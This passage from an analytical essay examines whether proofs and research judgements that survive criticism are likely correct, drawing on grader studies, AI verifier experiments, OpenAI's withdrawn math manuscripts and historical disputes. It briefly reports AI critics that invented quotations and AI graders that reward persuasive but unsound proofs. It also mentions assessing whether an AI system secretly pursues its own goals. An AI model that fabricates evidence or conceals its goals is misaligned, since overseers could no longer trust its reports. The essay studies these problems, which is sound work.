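| Average | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The graders accepted about a quarter of the proofs. At that rate, two graders with a kappa of 0.77 would agree on about 50 of the 55 proofs, and two with a kappa of 0.48 would agree on about 44. The drop for the first pair therefore comes from about six proofs, and the sample is too small to say which graders agree most closely.

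Nader and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to partial credit. Each person first gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, then decided for themselves which answers counted as correct. Two graders can therefore see the same gap in a proof and give different verdicts if only one considers it minor. Judges of critiques have the same difficulty, since Marro and colleagues tell them to reject a critique if the flaw it identifies is trivial.

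### Proofs that look complete

Graders can also give a proof credit for looking finished. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared AI graders with experts on 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models answered each problem, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the answers, or about 45 minutes per proof. The experts graded only problems in fields where they had published. Two of them graded each problem independently where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The experts marked where each error occurred and gave full credit to valid proofs that used a different method from the reference solution.

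Seven AI models then graded the same proofs, and some gave scores that were much too high. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was too high by up to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%, so the experts must have failed at least about a quarter of the proofs that Llama passed.

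Gonzalez and colleagues report that models like Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes reward persuasive language that lacks logical soundness. They also cite earlier audits in which AI graders relied on style and favoured an authoritative tone. A proof laid out like a complete argument can thus earn credit that its reasoning does not deserve. The mathematicians in the research-level study found that an AI-written answer often contained just one false claim or unjustified assumption, stated confidently and sometimes introduced as a "well-known result". Different models occasionally took the same false shortcut, so a reader comparing their answers would have seen them agree.

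Length affects graders too. In the graph theory study, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's proofs averaged about 4,000 words for the plain question and 7,600 with the step-by-step instruction. GPT-4o, the AI grader, accepted 4 of the 11 shorter proofs and none of the longer ones. Human graders accepted 21% of the shorter proofs and 18% of the longer ones, although they too had trouble finding the core argument. The AI grader seems to have responded mainly to length, though eleven proofs is a small sample. Under the rules of Marro and colleagues, a critic could attack such long proofs as obscure.

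Asking a judge to rule on one alleged error should reduce these effects, because the judge focuses more on a single step and less on the overall impression. But a critique can also be more convincing than it deserves to be. For example, the critics trained by Kenton and colleagues invented quotations.

### Errors that remain after eight checks

Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of how well surviving criticism indicates correctness, although that was not the subject of their paper, *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*. They trained models on proofs from more than 2,000 textbooks, then tested them on 300 problems from textbooks excluded from the training. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed each answer eight times, and an answer passed only if no review found a substantive error.

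To measure how reliable this was, mathematicians checked 600 of the answers, 100 from each of six subjects. A random sample would have contained few answers that failed by a single vote. Fang and colleagues therefore sorted the answers into four groups by how many of the eight reviews had found no error, and aimed to draw 25 per subject from each group. The mathematicians saw the problem, a reference solution and the answer, but not the reviews. They counted false statements, invalid inferences, missing hypotheses and materially incomplete arguments as substantive errors, but not flaws of style or notation.

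| Reviews that found no error | Share of all answers | Answers in which people found a substantive error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 4.1% to 12.3% |
| 7 of 8 | 7.8% | 30.2% | 23.1% to 38.2% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | 18.1% | 76.4% | 69.0% to 82.7% |
| 0 of 8 | 31.8% | 96.4% | 92.3% to 98.6% |

The sample included 150 answers from each group, regardless of the group's share of all answers, so the overall estimates give more weight to answers from larger groups. The intervals come from repeatedly resampling whole problems, because answers to the same hard problem are likely to fail together.

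About one in thirteen answers that passed all eight reviews had a substantive error. Answers with one objection were four times as likely to have one, and the intervals for the two error rates do not overlap. But people accepted about two thirds of the answers with one objection, so many of those objections were false alarms.

The table also allows a rough estimate of the quantities in Bayes' rule. Of every 100 answers, about 50 had an error, and about 3 of those passed, so the eight reviews together caught about 94% of flawed answers. They also rejected about 10 of the 49 answers that people accepted, or 21%. If seven clean reviews had been enough to pass, only 10% of the answers that people accepted would have failed, but 11% of the passing answers would have had an error.

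A surviving answer is this likely to be right partly because about half of the answers were right to begin with. If only one answer in ten were right, as might be the case for open problems, a surviving answer would be right 58% of the time at the same rates.

Repeating the review eight times helps less than using eight independent critics would. All eight reviews objected to about 61% of the flawed answers, and 6% of the flawed answers passed all eight. If every review had the same independent chance of missing a flawed answer, that chance would have to be 71% for 6% to pass all eight, and all eight would then almost never object to the same answer. Some errors are obvious to nearly every copy of the model and others to hardly any, so a ninth review would probably add little.

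The reviewing model saw a reference solution, which critics of an answer to an open question do not have, so their approval is probably weaker evidence that the answer is correct. The published shares are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Fang and colleagues report that 42.3% of all answers passed all eight reviews, but in their main comparison the pass rate was 13% for the untrained model and 44% for the best one. The table's caption also contains an instruction about how to report its entries, which raises some doubt about whether the numbers are final. The estimates of 94% and 21% depend directly on those shares, while the error rate within each group depends on them much less.

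### Where a proof first goes wrong

A second mathematician independently graded 180 of the 600 answers. The two agreed on whether to accept the answer in 89.4% of cases (kappa 0.77, interval 0.69 to 0.84). If every answer has a correct verdict and both people make mistakes independently and equally often, each is wrong about 5.6% of the time. They would probably agree more often on a representative sample, because answers that divided the AI reviews made up half of this sample but make up only about a quarter of all answers.

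They agreed much less about where the errors were. When both rejected an answer, they named the same step as its first error 52.8% of the time and came within one step of each other 76.9% of the time. Some tests, such as the one Pandit and colleagues used for olympiad problems, credit an AI checker only when it names the same first error as an expert. A second expert might not meet that standard either, so a low score does not always mean that the checker's objection was wrong.

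Disagreement about which error comes first matters less for critique-resilience than it seems to, because an answer fails as soon as one valid critique succeeds, even if that critique concerns a later error. Two critics can name different steps and both be right, and the judge only has to decide whether the step a critic named is faulty.

### Choosing between research proposals

Experts disagree much more outside witness-admitting domains. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied how well people and AI models judge proposals for research on AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Four of ten researchers, who had six months to four years of experience in the field, scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing it with one other person.

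The experimenters then took pairs of proposals written for the same question and checked whether researchers preferred the same one. They compared each researcher only with the two people from the other discussion, so that partners who had persuaded each other would not count as agreeing independently. With two proposals to choose from, chance agreement is 50%.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
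|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not improve agreement overall. Only the judgements that people still held with strong confidence afterwards were clearly better than chance, and these made up 65 of the 353 comparisons.

The researchers had about six minutes per proposal for their first scores. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. More time would probably have prevented some disagreements, because Baig and colleagues found that people had sometimes misread a proposal, which can be resolved by quoting the text. Other disagreements were about how well a technique would work. The text can't settle those, and the only decisive evidence may be the result of the research.

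To build a benchmark, the experimenters kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. They also allowed each proposal to appear at most ten times, which left 92 pairs. Based on 85 of these pairs, they estimate that another expert would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. This estimate combines scores from different people, because for many pairs no other researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Both figures come from pairs selected for clear preferences. Over all the same-question comparisons, agreement was about the level expected by chance.

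The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, barely above chance for a test of this size. The others ranged from about 41% to a little above 50%. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs of proposals written for different questions, but its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. A likely reason, Baig and colleagues found, is that models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the instructions told both them and the researchers not to focus on this. When the experimenters removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

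Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance here. Baig and colleagues warn that with so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, which makes it hard to rank the models.

These results show that AI models do not yet predict experts' preferences well, but a model that matched those preferences could still be wrong. If there is a right answer, disagreement shows that at least one judge is wrong, but judges can also agree on an error. Bowkis and colleagues point out that most 19th-century physicists believed in the aether, a substance thought to carry light waves, without good evidence for it. A panel of those physicists would have agreed to reject a valid objection.

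### Splitting a judgement into parts

Debate is supposed to make hard judgements easier by splitting them up until a person only has to decide one small part. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this may not work for research on AI safety, because experts will disagree about some of the parts.

Their example is an assessment of whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing goals of its own. Researchers cannot safely deploy the system and wait to see what it does, so they run experiments on other models, including some deliberately trained to misbehave. A critic might object that one of these experiments is weak evidence about the new system. The judge can check the code and the statistics but must still decide how relevant the experiment is. If the judge overestimates its relevance, any assessment that relies on it may be wrong, even if the calculations are correct.

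Bowkis and colleagues concede that splitting can still help, provided each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They consider it an open question how often this holds for safety research.

Splitting a question into easier parts may also not be enough if people have to judge many of them. Suppose a person judges a whole question correctly 60% of the time, and each of its ten parts 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will get all ten parts right only 35% of the time. In a debate, the person avoids this problem by judging only one disputed part, but with research judgements the two sides may also disagree about which part matters.

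Better discussion might make the parts easier to judge. Bowkis and colleagues mention structured methods in which experts give their opinions, exchange reasons and revise, but expect these won't be enough for the hardest questions. The discussions in TASTE were of this kind, and agreement improved only among people who were already confident or became confident.

Experimenters can test whether splitting a problem into parts helps people judge it by using questions whose answers the experimenters know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts problems that a specialist can judge reliably, or using completed research whose results the AI model has not seen. The non-experts could judge one group of problems whole and another part by part. Their accuracy on each part would show whether the parts are easier to judge, and the accuracy of their final verdicts would show whether the advantage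 remains after they combine the parts.

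## What happened when long proofs were opened to critics

Publishing a long proof is an uncontrolled test of its critique-resilience. Anyone can criticize it, with any tools and for any length of time, but nobody has to, and critics needn't report how much they read. So the public record shows people criticizing real answers to open questions, but it leaves out most of what an experimenter would have recorded.

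### One wrong sign in 722 manuscripts

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems. On October 6, 2026, the company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. In the release notes, OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026).

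OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. In one of them, a sign was +1 when it should have been −1. With the correct sign, a theorem used in the argument no longer applies because one of its conditions fails. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two other papers relied on.

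A wrong sign is close to an ideal error for a critic to point out, because a judge can check the objection using just the line that contains the sign, a short calculation and the exact statement of the theorem.

The two dependent papers are harder for critics to check. Even if every step in such a paper follows from the one before it, the paper can fail because of a mistake in another document, which a critic who reads only that paper won't see. This dependence also means that the 722 manuscripts can't be counted as independent tests.

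Other manuscripts in the release also depend on one another. One is a 62-page proof that no algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that it relies on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed at the time. If each of the three papers had an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole argument would have an 86% chance of being right.

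OpenAI withdrew the three proofs but did not say that the statements they were meant to prove were false. As with the false factorisation of the polynomial, a critic had refuted an argument, but the conclusion may still be true.

The company also revised 14 other manuscripts. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the changes: repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and a correction to one outdated citation. Under Marro and colleagues' rules, a repair confirms that the critic was right, so some of these 14 would count as failures, though the outdated citation probably would not. Depending on how many count, 3 to 17 of the 722 manuscripts failed (0.4% to 2.4%).

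Leech and colleagues gave the same totals on October 10, four days after the release, and the count may have grown since. They add that repairs are normal in research at this level.

### Why 2.4% is not an error rate

Nie and colleagues found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints they examined. If those 11 were a random sample of the October manuscripts, we could be fairly confident that at least three quarters of the manuscripts contain a mistake. All 11 main conclusions held, but a sample that small can't rule out that up to about a quarter of the manuscripts' main conclusions are wrong. The 11 may not be typical, but the difference between the public count of 2.4% and the 100% in this sample suggests that the public count depends more on how hard people looked than on how many mistakes there were.

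Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, so mistakes in the written argument matter less for those. The other 58% depend entirely on readers to check them. But on October 10, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the Lean proofs matched the original problems. Torres notes that in mid-November, people had still not run Kevin Buzzard's checks on many of the results.

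Some of the most careful reading went to a result that needed it least as a check on correctness. One manuscript proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, in 199 pages. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. The result was one of those that already had a Lean proof, with a formal statement of only nine lines. Experts still had good reason to study the manuscript, since they wanted to understand the ideas.

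Many of the other manuscripts are unpleasant to read. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, complains that OpenAI spread its results over 719 files without properly crediting earlier ideas, and that the proofs are extremely hard to follow. She thinks a journal or conference would easily reject them all. If she is right about the writing, critics could object to many of these manuscripts as obscure under the rules of Marro and colleagues. In public, though, a mathematician who finds a manuscript unreadable can stop reading without objecting, and the manuscript still counts as unrefuted.

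### A 940-page draft

On November 20, a few hours after Levent Alpöge released his Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Ravi Vakil posted a draft by Alessandro Masullo. The draft aims to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a large family of functions related to the zeta function. Masullo had worked on it for 12 years without AI. Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, wrote that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been studying it closely for months and that it was "so far looking good". The plan had been to spend another year polishing the text and consulting more experts, but Vakil now asked readers to check the draft quickly and fill any small gaps.

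About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, goes through some of the draft's problems page by page.

Masullo's approach uses a trace formula, an equation with information about prime numbers on one side and information about the zeros of a function on the other. He first works out the contribution of each prime separately. He then has to combine infinitely many primes into one formula and deduce the hypothesis from it. More than 300 pages on individual primes appear to be largely complete. The later steps are not:

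| Part of the draft | What the argument needs there | What the draft contains |
|---|---|---|
| Section 11.3.2.1 | A theorem that the remaining primes contribute nothing | A statement that uses a symbol v without specifying which v it covers |
| Section 12.3, page 514 | The step that combines the separate pieces | A heading and a footnote, "Include section." |
| Chapter 13 | The deduction of the hypothesis from the trace formula | Two pages, with theorems that nobody has stated |
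| Chapter 14 | A bound taken from a theorem in chapter 13 | A reference to one of those missing theorems |

The draft also has 17 broken cross-references. APPSO describes an AI-assisted review by a reader on LessWrong, who thought the work on individual primes was probably a real contribution but argued that the step to all primes is nearly equivalent to the generalised Riemann hypothesis. If that is right, writing the missing section may be as hard as solving the original problem.

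Anyone can confirm these objections by opening page 514 and seeing that the argument is not there. A judge could uphold such a critique in a minute without knowing any number theory. But pointing out an omission does not show that any statement in the draft is false. Vakil's correspondents may have reported other problems too.

Masullo already knew that the draft was unfinished. 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), another Chinese report, says that the manuscript mentions scattered gaps known to both Masullo and Conrad. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the draft is far from ready by Masullo's own account.

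According to IANS (2026), an Indian news agency, Vakil said Masullo would have to resolve the issues before anyone could accept the proof. Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post by Richard DeMillo, quotes Conrad as saying the manuscript was "undergoing major revision". In late November, experts could not yet judge whether the method would work.

The record does not show that AI models found in eight hours what an expert had missed for months. Conrad knew about gaps and was helping Masullo improve the draft, rather than ruling on whether it was correct. A missing section is also among the easiest faults to find in a long proof. We learn very little from this case about how well these readers would detect a subtle error in the 300 finished pages.

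Fast criticism was still useful. Vakil's announcement had suggested that any gaps would be small, but within a day the public had good reason to think the central step was missing. DeMillo defends slower review because reviewers question the ideas behind a proof. He has a point, since Masullo can't learn from a list of missing pages whether the approach is worth another year of work.

### Proofs that critics had years to read

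In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. He set aside a region with at most five neighbours, coloured the rest of the map, and then put the region back. If its neighbours already used all four colours, he freed one by swapping two colours along a connected chain of regions. With five neighbours he sometimes needed two swaps, and he assumed that one would not interfere with the other.

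Mathematicians accepted Kempe's proof for 11 years. In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map of 25 regions on which the two swaps do interfere. Anybody can verify this with a few coloured pencils, so the judge's task was easy once Heawood had drawn the map. The proof is only a few pages long, and short counterexamples to its argument existed from the start, but an error that is easy to check can still be hard to find.

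Heawood had refuted only Kempe's argument. Heawood's map can be coloured with four colours, and in 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem with the help of a computer.

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture had the opposite outcome. Announced in 1998, it combined hundreds of pages of text with a large amount of computer calculation. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned 12 referees, who reported after about four years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the calculations. The journal published it anyway. Hales was not satisfied, and in 2014 he and his collaborators completed a formal proof that removed the remaining doubt.

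In this case, the proof that survived criticism was correct, and the referees were unusually clear about what they had not checked. But their 99% was a personal estimate, and nobody knows how often referees who feel that certain of a proof like this are right.

In the dispute over the abc conjecture, critics found a specific fault, but the two sides did not accept a common judge. The conjecture relates the prime factors of two numbers to those of their sum. Shinichi Mochizuki posted a proof of about 500 pages in 2012. Six years later, Cook (2018) found it fascinating "because nobody understands it".

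Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited Mochizuki in Kyoto for a week in March 2018 and then published their objection. They argued that the proof of Corollary 3.12, in the third of Mochizuki's four papers, has a gap that small changes cannot repair. Mochizuki replied that their simplifications of the theory were invalid and that they had therefore refuted a different theory. In 2021 the journal of Mochizuki's institute published the proof.

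Scholze and Stix named the corollary where they think the argument fails, as a critique should. But a judge who looks only at that corollary cannot decide who is right, because the dispute is about whether the critics' simplification is legitimate. Settling that would require understanding much of the theory, which the short excerpt was supposed to make unnecessary.

Because this critique is unresolved, Mochizuki's proof still counts as critique-resilient by Marro and colleagues' standard. Most number theorists nevertheless continued to regard the abc conjecture as unproved. When two respected specialists raise a detailed objection, mathematicians generally expect the author to answer it in a way that others can follow. This stricter standard is sensible for a proof that other people want to build on.

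These three cases are famous because something unusual happened in each. They show that an error can last for 11 years and that a dispute can have no accepted ruling, but we can't use them to estimate how often either happens.

### Paying people to look for errors

Some financial systems accept results by default and depend on critics to catch mistakes. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. It takes a lot of computation for every computer to repeat every transaction, so an optimistic rollup lets one operator process a batch elsewhere and post only the result. The operator also puts down a deposit.

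Other people then have a fixed period, commonly about a week, to challenge the result. A challenger also puts down a deposit. The two sides use the halving procedure to find a single disputed step, which the blockchain carries out itself. The loser forfeits their deposit, and the winner usually receives part of it. If nobody proves fraud in time, the result becomes final.

Such a system has a nearly perfect judge, since a computer can always carry out one step. It can still accept a false result if no honest person is checking, and checking costs money. Suppose repeating a batch costs $10 and catching a false result earns $5,000. On average, checking pays only if more than one batch in 500 is false. If fraud is rarer than that, a checker who works only for the reward loses money and will eventually stop, and dishonest operators can then cheat with little risk. Researchers call this problem,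 which gets worse as fraud becomes rarer, the verifier's dilemma.

People who keep their own money in a rollup have another reason to check, but each may hope that somebody else will do it. Another remedy is to plant errors, which Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwiessner proposed in 2017 for Truebit, a related system that pays people to verify computations. Suppose one batch in 100 is deliberately false and the reward is still $5,000. Checkers then earn an average of $50 per batch between them, enough to cover the costs of five people. They can't tell a planted error from a real one, so they have to check everything.

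Mathematicians are rarely paid for finding an error in a stranger's manuscript. They mostly gain reputation, and much more of it for refuting a famous claim than an obscure one. Some also object to doing this work for an AI company. The Chinese report on OpenAI's withdrawals quotes one group of professional mathematicians as saying that nobody had asked for the manuscripts. The group urged its colleagues to stop working with the company.

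Mathematics also has no natural deadline for objections. The nearest equivalent is the rule for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis. IANS reports that a proof must undergo at least two years of scrutiny after journal publication and gain broad acceptance among mathematicians. Kempe's proof would have met both conditions.

### Survival through neglect

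A paper may be unrefuted only because nobody has tried to refute it. This is the main weakness of the public record as evidence, and it gets worse as AI models write more papers. A specialist who spent one week on each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need nearly 14 years to examine them all, and no single specialist could judge all of the subjects.

Surviving criticism is much weaker evidence when most answers never get a critic. In the earlier example with 100 answers, 60 of them right, a surviving answer was right with probability 0.84. Suppose instead that only one answer in ten gets a critic, and that nobody knows which ones do. The critics and judges are as good as before, but right answers now survive 99.5% of the time and wrong ones 92.8% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a survivor is then right with probability 0.62, barely above the initial 0.60.

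If we know which answers had a critic, we can estimate each answer's chance of being right more accurately than this average does. Answers that survived a critic are still right with probability 0.84, and answers that had no critic stay at 0.60. A list of all survivors that doesn't show which ones had a critic mixes the two groups.

The October withdrawals have the same problem. Three withdrawals are 0.4% of 722 manuscripts, but if critics had seriously examined only 50 in the first day, they would be 6% of those examined. We can't choose between these figures without knowing how many manuscripts critics examined, and even then the ones they chose might have been unusual.

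Download counts don't show how thoroughly a proof has been checked, because people can download a paper without checking it. A statement that experts have read it doesn't show this either, since an expert may read for the main ideas and skip the calculations. Conrad spent months on Masullo's draft, but that alone doesn't show which pages were checked line by line.

A useful report on criticism would give at least:

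- who the critics were, including the names and versions of any AI models;
- how long they worked, and what they stood to gain from finding an error;
- which parts they checked line by line, and which they only skimmed or took on trust;
- how many objections they raised, and what happened to each one.

The last item matters because an answer that survived 20 serious objections has probably had more scrutiny than one that received none. The referees of the Kepler proof supplied some of this information when they told the editors that they could not certify the calculations. Later readers therefore knew which part still needed checking, and Hales spent years working on it.

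Effort is still only a rough guide to the chance of finding an error. A hundred runs of the same AI model may all miss a false step that a specialist would notice in an afternoon. Before asking critics to examine a new manuscript, an editor could measure their chance of finding errors more directly by giving them similar manuscripts with planted errors and recording how many they find. Critics who find 60% of the planted errors will not necessarily find 60% of the unknown ones, but if they find hardly any, the new manuscript's survival is very weak evidence that it is correct.
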